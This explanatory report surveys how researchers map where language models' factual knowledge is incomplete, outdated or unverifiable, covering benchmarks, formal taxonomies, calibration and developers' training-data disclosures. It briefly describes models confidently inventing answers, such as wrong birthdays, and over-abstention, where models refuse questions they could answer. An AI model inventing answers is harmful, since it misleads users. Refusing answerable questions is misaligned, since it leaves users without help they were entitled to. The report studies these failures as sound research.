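# Knowledge boundary mapping: finding where a language model's training data is incomplete, outdated or unverifiable

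## What is a knowledge boundary, and what would a map of one show?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. It can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, because training leaves traces of those facts in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably from its parameters and those it cannot. A knowledge map records where that line falls by subject, period, language and kind of question.

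A knowledge boundary is blurred, and it shifts with the wording of a question. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a frontier that depends on the task, the domain and the prompting. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the knowledge held in a model's parameters from the knowledge a tester can elicit with a limited set of phrasings. One wrong answer therefore does not prove that a fact is missing, and a map based on a single phrasing per fact will probably understate the model's knowledge.

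### How a model comes to hold facts

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, up to some date. In pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, they run the model over this text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the words that come next. Developers don't enter facts individually, but a model that has processed thousands of sentences about Canberra ends up giving "Canberra" a high probability after a question about the capital of Australia. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) writes factual question answering as a conditional probability, p(answer | question), which rests on statistical associations between pieces of text.

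How firmly such an association forms depends on coverage, meaning how much information the training data contains about a subject and how often it appears. Canberra is well covered, but most facts are not. Researchers call the many facts that appear only rarely in training data the long tail. A model may also fail to learn or retain a fact that is in the data. *LMEnt* (2025) followed facts through pretraining and found that a model kept both learning and forgetting them, with the largest share of facts learned in the last 20,000 training steps.

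A trained language model contains no list of its facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites evidence that factual associations sit mainly in one type of component, the MLP layers, but this does not provide an index that someone could read. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) describe facts as spread across billions of opaque parameters, which makes each fact very hard for developers to inspect, verify or update. They therefore propose moving much of the factual knowledge into an external database. Anyone who wants to know what facts an ordinary model holds has to find out indirectly, mostly by asking it questions.

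After pretraining, a model is fine-tuned, which means it is trained for a shorter time on selected examples that turn it into an assistant. *The Future of Facts* reviews research suggesting that fine-tuning is a poor way to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Models learn new facts slowly this way, and trying to teach them new facts can lead them to make false statements. Fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to use what it already learned in pretraining. Facts added through fine-tuning also generalise poorly. For example, a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn from this that B is A.

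A model's parameters stop changing when it is released. Newer information reaches the user only if the developer retrains or edits the model, or if the product uses retrieval, which fetches documents from the web or a database when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Without such updates or retrieval, the model's knowledge has a cutoff. The stated cutoff is the date the developer publishes, the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked, and the effective cutoff is the date when tests show its knowledge of a given source or subject ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that these dates can differ by months or even years.

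### Incomplete, outdated and unverifiable answers

Multiple-choice questions can reveal incomplete knowledge. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) put thousands of them to 30 openly downloadable models. One asked what appears on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant. Only four of the 30 models chose the right answer from the four options, fewer than the seven or eight expected from random guessing. All 30 gave the right diameter for a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India. Encyclopedic sources cover such things more systematically than the details of popular novels, so a question that looks much harder to a human reader can be easier for a model.

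A model's knowledge can be outdated even when its training data covers a topic well. Suppose someone asks what a monthly bus pass costs. The city raised the fare in March, but the model's training text ends the autumn before. Hundreds of pages in that text quote the old price, and the more such pages there are, the more firmly the model will give that price.

Unverifiable knowledge is harder to notice. If someone asks why the bakery in a great-grandmother's village closed in 1931, the model may give a reason, such as a flood or a bankruptcy. The reason may even be correct, but no surviving record can confirm it. Answers that nobody can readily check are also common well outside family history. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from its parameters alone, then compared claims from the articles with outside evidence.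 On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted only 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 30.5%. An auditor who counted only contradicted claims would have found very few problems and missed that 30.5%. Some of those unverified claims may have good support in sources that the study didn't consult, such as library books. The verdicts also came from another language model, and a human annotator checked only a small sample of them.

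All of these answers can come out in the same confident prose because the same process produces them. Statements of birthdays, fares and reasons for bankruptcy occur millions of times in the training text, so the model has learned how to phrase them whether or not it has learned the particular fact. The wording therefore gives readers little help in spotting errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators became worse at recognising a chatbot's errors as its answers grew more plausible and fluent. It also cites earlier work in which longer answers raised users' confidence even when they were less accurate.

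### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model makes fluently and confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

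Their explanation starts from an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and sort one from the other. Any language model can serve as the sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is bounded below by the rate at which it missorts:

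generation error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are in aggregate, which they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The missorting rate is high for any birthday missing from the training data, because a model can't infer it from a pattern. A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays there appear exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of questions about birthdays right after pretraining.

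This result does not make errors inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none. It applies to models that fit their training text well and have had no further training. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not taught models to hold back from guessing because of how tests are marked. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better than a blank. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and a guess scores better than a blank only when p is above one half. One half is then the confidence threshold, the probability of being right below which a system should not simply answer.

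A model abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer or because nobody can determine it. In a policy refusal, a rule forbids the answer regardless of what the model knows. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) uses "abstention" for both but separates the reasons. Under its scheme, a system declines fully if the question has no answer, if the system has no confidence in its response, or if answering would conflict with human values. A map of knowledge boundaries needs this distinction because a model that declines to give a stranger's home address may or may not have the address in its parameters, so a tester shouldn't count the refusal as ignorance. A model can also avoid every hallucination by declining questions it could have answered correctly, which is called over-abstention.

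Good abstention depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right.

### What a map adds to a confidence score

A system can score its confidence in a single answer by using the probabilities the model assigned to the words, measuring agreement among repeated attempts, or prompting the model to rate its own confidence. It can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect properties such as whether the model has learned about the person in question. These methods score one answer at the time it is given, whereas a map is built from many earlier answers that somebody has checked, grouped by topic.

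Suppose a model gives four answers, each with 90% confidence. The invented map below shows how differently they deserve to be treated.

| Domain | Correct among past answers at 90% confidence | Reliable up to | Can someone check a new answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School chemistry | 95% | No practical limit | Yes, in any textbook |
| Income tax rules | 92% | End of 2024 | Yes, on the tax office's website |
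| History of small towns | 45% | No practical limit | Sometimes, in local archives |
| Motives of people who left no papers | No score possible | Does not apply | No |

The four rows would look alike from the score alone, and ordinary calibration tests might not reveal the problem. If nine questions in ten concern chemistry and one in ten concerns small towns, the overall share correct is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or exactly 90%. The model would then appear perfectly calibrated even though more than half of its confident statements about small towns are wrong. The 92% in the tax row comes from questions about years up to 2024, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is on this year's rules, and the last row has nothing to calibrate against.

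A map has the opposite weakness, because it cannot show which answers about small towns are among the 45% that are correct. Only a score on each individual answer can help with that. The two work best together, with the map used to adjust how far to trust the score in each domain.

### Maps that exist

The closest published work to a map by subject is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models answered without search and were told to say so if they did not know. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower it. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall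 score, 4.8, and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 was more reliable on business and Grok 4 on health and science. A map of one model's knowledge therefore does not apply to another.

Scores have risen a lot in the year since. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, even after a revision that removed the easiest questions and lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68% but a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is the better source depends on whether the user can catch errors.

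A model's knowledge varies by language, period and region as well as by subject. Mosolova and Seddah asked the same 3,300 questions in six European languages, and average accuracy across their models fell from 51% in English and French to 45% in Dutch. The models also did better on older periods than on recent ones. In a small comparison with people, human scores declined gradually as questions within a topic got harder, whereas models that were weak on a topic were about equally weak on its easy and hard questions. That seems a good reason to map by topic rather than by difficulty. They tested only open models of modest size, but at least the regional gap also appears in frontier models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) found that frontier models lost 14.5 points on average when questions moved from widely documented regional facts to knowledge found mainly in local sources, while smaller open models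 lost 14.4.

Every map of this kind misses whatever the people who chose its questions overlooked. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents a browsing tool for the machine-written encyclopedia, points out that a model can score near the maximum on a fixed question set while large areas of weak or unverifiable knowledge go unmeasured. One way round this is to let the model choose its own subjects. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, instead use a program that learns by trial and error to generate questions on both sides of a model's boundary. Dividing a question set into finer topics also makes each topic's score less certain, because it rests on fewer questions. AA-Omniscience has roughly 140 questions per topic, but the public tenth of it has about 14, few enough that an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Jackson and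 colleagues warn against using the public set for single domains.

### Who uses them

Developers can use a map to decide where a model should answer and where it should hold back, and to check whether further training has made it hold back too often. Companies that build products on a model can use the map to decide which questions should trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low rate of wrong guesses, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku in their results, may work well in a product with search, because it is more likely to pass a question on than to invent an answer.

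Users mostly get a much coarser map. Anthropic's five-minute video tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as solid on widely covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. That is a fair rule for deciding what to verify, but it is too general for someone asking about a particular tax rule or town.

A reasoning test is worth little if the model saw the questions and answers in training, so researchers also use the date column to look for material it cannot have seen. Another method is to keep questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with 90% of those in AA-Omniscience. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, relies on new material and keeps collecting newly published competition problems. This works only if the problems are newer than the model's training data, and a stated cutoff is not always a reliable guide to that.

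## What kinds of unreliable knowledge are there?

A model can score low in one domain of a knowledge map for several reasons. The facts may be missing from its training data, it may have learned them but fail to produce them, or the right answers may have changed since training. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a useful map has to distinguish them. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* makes the most formal attempt to do this, and its definitions are a good starting point, though they leave some practical gaps.

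### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

The survey draws three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary contains the facts a model got right in a test with every phrasing the tester tried. The parametric boundary contains everything stored in the model's parameters, including facts the model gives only when the question is phrased the right way. The universal boundary contains everything people know and can express as a question with an answer.

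These boundaries separate four types of knowledge. For a given fact, let Q be the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express it, and let Q̂ be the smaller set that a tester tries. P(a | q) is the probability the model assigns to answer a after question q, and ε is a threshold the tester picks.

A fact is "prompt-agnostic known" if the model passes on every phrasing in the test:

P(a | q) > ε for every (q, a) in Q̂

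The capital of Australia would belong here for practically any current model.

A fact is "prompt-sensitive known" if the model fails on some phrasing in the test but passes on another, which the tester may or may not have tried:

P(a | q) > ε for at least one (q, a) in Q, and P(a | q) < ε for at least one (q, a) in Q̂

Suppose ε is 0.5. A model gives "the Boardwalk" a probability of 0.8 when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but gives "Oasis" only 0.3 when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The fact is in the model's parameters, but the model doesn't reliably produce it.

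A fact is "model-specific unknown" if people know it but no phrasing at all gets it out of this model:

P(a | q) < ε for every (q, a) in Q

The vote count at a village council meeting in 1974 is a likely example if the minutes exist only on paper.

Finally, something is "model-agnostic unknown" if people don't know it either, so that no question-and-answer pair expresses it:

Q = ∅

The number of planets in the universe is an example.

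The survey suggests better prompts for prompt-sensitive knowledge, and retrieval, further training or direct edits to the parameters for model-specific unknowns. It recommends that the model decline or ask a clarifying question when it faces a model-agnostic unknown. It also criticizes existing refusal methods for not separating the two types of unknowns, because models then refuse questions that a search would have answered.

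### Can a test prove that a fact is missing?

A tester can't prove that a fact is model-specific unknown, however many prompts fail, because that would require trying every pair in Q, and there are almost endless ways to phrase a question. In practice, the label means that nobody has yet found a prompt that works. A single success is good evidence that the model holds the fact.

The number of facts a model seems to be missing can depend heavily on how thoroughly the tester searches for a wording that works. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on a set of true facts. The model got 24% right with one phrasing per fact and 50% when a right answer to any of several paraphrases counted. When a program adjusted the wording to make the right answer more probable, while keeping close to the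 original meaning, the figure rose to 70%. Such a program could raise the score by putting the answer into the question, so the researchers also ran it on false "facts". It got the model to give the false answer only 3.4% of the time, about the same as ordinary paraphrases.

Asking a model the same question many times can also fail to reveal a fact it encodes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models, and trained a probe to score the answers from the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The researchers had to add the right answer to the sampled ones by hand in those cases, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. But a tester who read only the outputs would have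 recorded those facts as absent.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on stronger models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using two tasks. In one, the model completed the text leading up to the fact. In the other, it answered a question placed after that text. A fact counted as encoded if the model got it right in more than half of its gradable responses to either task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. To count as knowing a fact, a model also had to answer four ordinary questions about it, two in the order of the source text and two reversed. The frontier models failed this test on 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and on 11–12% when they could reason first. In most of these failures, the model had encoded the fact but couldn't recall it.

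These results also complicate the label "prompt-sensitive", because the direction of a question and the rarity of the fact mattered much more than the wording. Calderon and colleagues compared wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when it was reversed. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of encoded facts from the most visited pages but 63% from the least visited. A tester with limited time should therefore try questions in both directions before collecting more paraphrases. The near-complete encoding may not extend beyond Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training.

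Another approach defines the boundary by what is in the training data, regardless of what the model can say. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, did this for Pythia-12B, an older open model with public training data. They searched the data for documents that answered each of thousands of trivia questions, and had another language model judge whether each document was sufficient. An earlier method had labelled questions unanswerable if a model didn't get them right every time. Of those questions, 94.7% had an answer in the data. The share was the same for the whole test set (10,672 of 11,266 questions), so a failure by this model was almost no evidence that the fact was missing from its data. However, a model can be trained on a document and retain nothing from it. The approach also requires access to the training data.

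### Two gaps in the formal scheme

The survey's definition of model-agnostic unknowns contradicts itself. It starts from the set of all knowledge "known to human" and defines these unknowns as the members of that set that are unknown to humans. Taken literally, the definition covers nothing, except perhaps skills that people have but can't put into words.

An empty Q causes a further problem, because a condition on "every pair" is automatically true when there are no question-and-answer pairs. By the formulas, the number of planets in the universe would then be prompt-agnostic known and model-specific unknown as well as model-agnostic unknown. The fix is to start from "all conceivable knowledge", as Yin, Zhang and colleagues had done earlier, which leaves room for things nobody knows. The formula for prompt-agnostic known facts must then also require that Q̂ is not empty, and the formula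 for model-specific unknowns must require the same of Q.

The survey also puts ambiguous questions in this type, which seems a mistake for practical purposes. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, which is missing from the question but which the owner can supply.

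Outdated knowledge has no type of its own. The survey treats it as one cause of errors on model-specific unknowns, and the formula does fit. After the city raises the price of a bus pass, the new fare has a low probability under every phrasing. But the old fare still has a high probability, whereas a model that never saw any fare would probably spread its guesses over many numbers. Adding time to the formula captures the difference. A fact is stale for a model if

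P(old answer | q) > ε and P(current answer | q) < ε

A confidence score may flag a fact the model barely learned, but it can easily miss one the model learned well that has since changed. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared the uncertainty of 11 open models with whether the answers to 400 questions change over time. The correlations were only 0.17 to 0.35.

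### Other ways to divide the field

The known/unknown quadrant sets what a model has against what it can recognise or use. The version in Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, has four cells:

| | Model has the knowledge | Model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises or uses this correctly | Known known: it answers correctly | Known unknown: it admits that it doesn't know |
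| Fails to do so | Unknown known: it holds the fact but gets the question wrong | Unknown unknown: it invents an answer |

The quadrant separates two tasks for a developer, helping a model use the knowledge it has and teaching it to admit what it lacks. But researchers disagree about whose ignorance the quadrant describes. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines a known unknown as a question that people can't answer definitively. By this definition, Adam Kalai's birthday isn't a known unknown, since Kalai knows it, yet DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for it. Kusuma and colleagues redraw the quadrant so that one axis is whether a fact appears in the training data. The boundary survey assigns both of its unknown types to the known unknowns and leaves the unknown unknowns undefined. That assumes the model recognises its own ignorance, which DeepSeek-V3 failed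 to do when asked for Kalai's birthday.

FreshQA, a set of 600 questions from Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, has the clearest treatment of time. It puts questions in four classes:

- Never-changing, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing, where the answer typically changes over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers.
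- Fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year or less, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award.
- False-premise, such as in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

*HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, uses the same classes. The scheme mixes how fast an answer changes with whether the question has a false premise, which is unrelated to speed. The label "never-changing" can also mislead. One question in that class asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States. It has, permanently, but only since 2023, so a model with data ending in 2022 would probably have learned the opposite. The year of the last change is more useful than the class for deciding whether to trust a model, because what matters is whether that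 change came before or after the model's effective cutoff. Vu and colleagues asked their question writers to record that year.

Benchmarks that test abstention usually list reasons why a question has no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues use six: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the model's information is out of date, the question is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. They say that the list is not exhaustive and that the reasons can overlap. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) keeps five of them and drops outdated information. Amayuelas and colleagues add hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened if the United States had lost its war of independence. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes fabricated evidence and entities, and *Know2Guess* (Meng,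 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also builds questions around invented names.

Apart from staleness, the categories in these lists describe defects in the question or limits on what anyone knows, so the same labels work for every model. The lists therefore miss ordinary gaps in a particular model's knowledge. Kusuma and colleagues point out that such datasets leave out simple facts that a model may never have seen in training.

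The lists can also make abstention look like the right response when it isn't. One "unanswerable" question in the dataset by Yin, Sun and colleagues asks how long a boy's money will last if he earns 6 dollars and 18 dollars and spends "3 or 5" dollars a week. A helpful assistant would reply that it lasts eight weeks at 3 dollars a week and nearly five weeks at 5 dollars.

| Scheme | Same labels for every model? | Separate class for outdated facts? | Main practical use |
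|---|---|---|---|
| Four types in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* | Only for model-agnostic unknowns | No | Choosing between better prompts and new information |
| Known/unknown quadrant | No | No | Separating failures to use knowledge from failures to admit ignorance |
| FreshQA classes of Vu and colleagues | Yes | No, but it marks questions at risk | Deciding when to search |
| Scenarios of Kirichenko and colleagues | Yes, except for staleness | Yes | Testing abstention |

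### A working classification

Anyone deciding how a system should handle a question needs parts of all these schemes. Four questions cover most of what matters for that decision.

For most commercial models, an outsider can't directly check whether a fact is in the training data. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that encyclopedic facts are nearly always in the training data of frontier models, so checking for a fact's presence would rarely be enough to tell good answers from bad ones.

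The reliability of a model's knowledge depends partly on how often a fact appears in the training data and on the quality of the text it appears in. Rare facts are harder to recall, even when the model has encoded them. Models can also learn mistakes that many pages repeat, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

Answers change at different rates, and a model's answer may be outdated if the last change came after its effective cutoff. An old answer is sometimes still right by luck. Vu and colleagues note that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote in 2023, so a model trained in 2021 could have got that question right.

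Sometimes a public source can settle whether a model's answer is correct, sometimes only the user has the missing detail, and sometimes no available evidence is enough.

It is usually quicker to take these in reverse order, because measuring coverage is pointless for a question that nobody can settle. Checkability and rate of change also depend mostly on the question, so one set of labels can serve many models, but coverage has to be assessed for each model. Some of the labelling can be automated. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell questions with stable answers from questions with changing ones. Averaged over seven languages, it scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The classifier doesn't separate slow changes from fast ones, so it isn't enough on its own to decide between giving an answer with a date attached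 and running a search.

The four questions lead to six classes:

| Class | What puts a question there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | Good coverage, and no change since the effective cutoff | Answer |
| Ageing | Good coverage, but the answer changes every few years | Answer with a date |
| Expired | The answer changes within a year, or is newer than the data | Search |
| Thin | Few or poor sources in the data, but a source exists elsewhere | Search |
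| Incomplete | The answer depends on a detail that the user can supply | Ask |
| Unverifiable | No available evidence can settle it | Abstain |

Questions with false premises and subjective questions don't need separate classes. A premise is a claim that a system can classify like any other, and if solid knowledge shows that it is false, the system should correct it. If a question is subjective, the system can ask about the user's preferences or explain that the answer depends on them.

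Here are ten sample questions, several of them from the datasets above:

| Question | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|
| What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Solid | Answer: Pembroke Welsh corgis |
| In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | Solid | Answer: he did not play |
| How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Ageing | Answer with a date |
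| Which game won the most recent Spiel des Jahres? | Expired | Search |
| What appears on the pin that Katniss gets from a merchant? | Thin, at least for most of the open models that Mosolova and Seddah tested | Search |
| My dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her? | Incomplete | Ask for her weight |
| Which stock will perform best over the next ten years? | Unverifiable | Abstain |
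| Why did the bakery in my great-grandmother's village close in 1931, if no record survives? | Unverifiable | Abstain |
| What is the largest economy in Africa? | Ageing and incomplete | Search, then name the measure |
| What caused yesterday's power cut in Leeds? | Expired and perhaps unverifiable | Search, then abstain if nobody has established the cause |

For the question about Africa's largest economy, Pletenev and colleagues found that a dataset from 2020 gave Nigeria as the answer, while the right answer in 2025 was South Africa. The ranking can also depend on whether economies are compared at market exchange rates or adjusted for local prices. A system could ask which measure the user wants, but users would probably find it less annoying if it searched and gave the answer with its measure and date.

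The power cut is too recent for the training data, so the system should search first. If the network operator is still investigating, the search will find reports of the event but no established cause, and the system should abstain from giving one. Once the operator publishes its findings, a search can answer the question. Vu and colleagues expected questions to change class in this way. For example, they asked how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse, a false-premise question that would become an ordinary fast-changing one if he remarried. They therefore gave each question a date for its next review, and the labels in a knowledge map need review dates for the same reason.

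## What do developers publish about the coverage and age of their training data?

Knowing how much text on a subject was in a model's training data, and when the data ends, helps people judge whether the model's knowledge of that subject is thorough, incomplete or outdated. Outsiders have to estimate this by testing the model unless the developer publishes it. Researchers proposed standard ways to publish this information several years before ChatGPT.

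In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators would explain what it contains, what is missing, how and when they collected it, and whether the content dates from the same period. The difference between the collection date and the content's date matters for a knowledge map because a crawl, in which software downloads web pages automatically, may run in 2026 and collect mostly news articles from 2015.

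A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, its test results under different conditions and its training data. They accepted that some developers couldn't describe the training data in full, but asked for at least a breakdown of it by the factors that affect how well the model works.

In 2020, OpenAI published the share of GPT-3's training text that came from each main source, including 3% from Wikipedia. In 2023, it withheld how it had built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Large developers still publish model cards, but these contain little about the data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised OpenAI and Google for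 describing the data only very briefly in the cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

### Anthropic's two dates

Developers routinely publish only one fact about their training data, the cutoff date. OpenAI and Google usually state one cutoff per model, but Anthropic distinguishes two: the training data cutoff, which is the date when the training data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff, which is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable.

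The reliable date can be earlier because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Training data that ends in July 2026 can contain a year of articles about an election in July 2025, but only a few days of articles about one at the end of July 2026.

Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, about a model it released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 for both dates. This is a little surprising, because training data should contain relatively little about the last weeks before a cutoff. Anthropic may have given recent text extra weight in training, or the gap may be too short to show in dates that give only the month.

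The same page compares Fable 5.1 with three other models and lists a single "knowledge cutoff" for each: May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By October, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four models in a newer line-up and referred readers to another site for the two separate dates.

A single cutoff date is ambiguous when a developer uses two definitions of "cutoff". Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, gave July 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Haiku 4.5, five months later than the February date. The most likely explanation is that February is the reliable knowledge cutoff and July the training data cutoff. But a reader deciding whether to trust Haiku's answer about a rule that changed in April 2025 would reach opposite conclusions from the two pages. For Claude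 4, Anthropic (2025) used the same date, March 2025, for both the end of the public internet data and the point up to which the model's knowledge was most extensive and reliable.

The dates for Opus 5 are harder to reconcile. Its knowledge cutoff is May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, states that the company collected some of the training data as late as July 2026. It also states that the company's web crawler covered the period from March 2024 to July 2026. Yet Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, which Willison (2026) quotes, place events of June 2026 after its training data cutoff.

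All of this could be true if the latest data came from fine-tuning and contained little general news. The crawler dates don't fit that explanation very well, unless they describe when the crawler was running rather than which pages went into Opus 5. The earliest date is the safest to use, but it is a single date for every subject, and tests often find that a model's knowledge of a particular subject ends earlier.

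### What the EU makes developers publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of each model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

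The European Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, not to help users predict a model's errors, but several of its fields are relevant to the coverage and age of the training data.

The form starts with the provider's name, the versions of the model it covers and the date the model went on the market. The provider then ticks a size band for each type of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. These bands are too broad to be much use for current models. Maynard compared early filings in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same top band as SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

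The provider also gives the latest date on which it acquired or collected training data, as a single date for the whole collection. This date sets an outer limit on what the model could have learned, but a provider that adds a few recent documents to a much older collection can truthfully give the recent date. The provider describes the languages in the data and can add other characteristics, such as an emphasis on certain subjects.

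The second part of the form deals with sources, and the detail it demands varies by type:

- For public datasets, the provider lists the large ones by name and describes the rest.
- For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to disclose that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or something else. For other private datasets, it names those that are publicly known and describes the others in general terms.
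- For pages it crawled itself, it names its crawlers, gives the period of collection, describes the content and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data, it describes the products that the data came from.
- For synthetic data, which an AI model generated, it names the models involved if they are on the market.

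The list of domains could be the most useful field for a knowledge map because anyone could check whether a country's tax office, a medical journal or a local newspaper was among the main sources. But the scope of the requirement is unclear, as MLex reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The list also wouldn't show which pages the provider kept from each domain.

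The last part covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. If a provider trains a model further on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the content.

The form does not require providers to give the proportions of their data mixture. As Maynard points out, a provider that trained mostly on licensed data ticks the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset. The form also does not require the age of each source, which would be more useful than one date for everything. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges after the organisation had proposed exact figures on the size and composition of datasets.

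### Two summaries side by side

Some developers disclose much more in the form than others. The table compares Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, a family of models with openly available parameters and training data.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
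| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Latest date | Some data up to July 2026 | 28 April 2026 for pretraining |
| Public text datasets | Common Crawl by name, others only by type or hosting platform | Six large datasets by name, with a link to a full list |
| Other sources | Licensed and private data, a named crawler, user data, synthetic data and physical texts | Crawled and synthetic data, without details; no licensed, private or user data |
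| Languages | A "diverse range", with seven examples from English to Breton | More than 1,000, in proportion to how common they are on the web |
| Subjects | Code, mathematics, technical documentation and reference sites | Emphasis on law, medicine and science, with named datasets for each |
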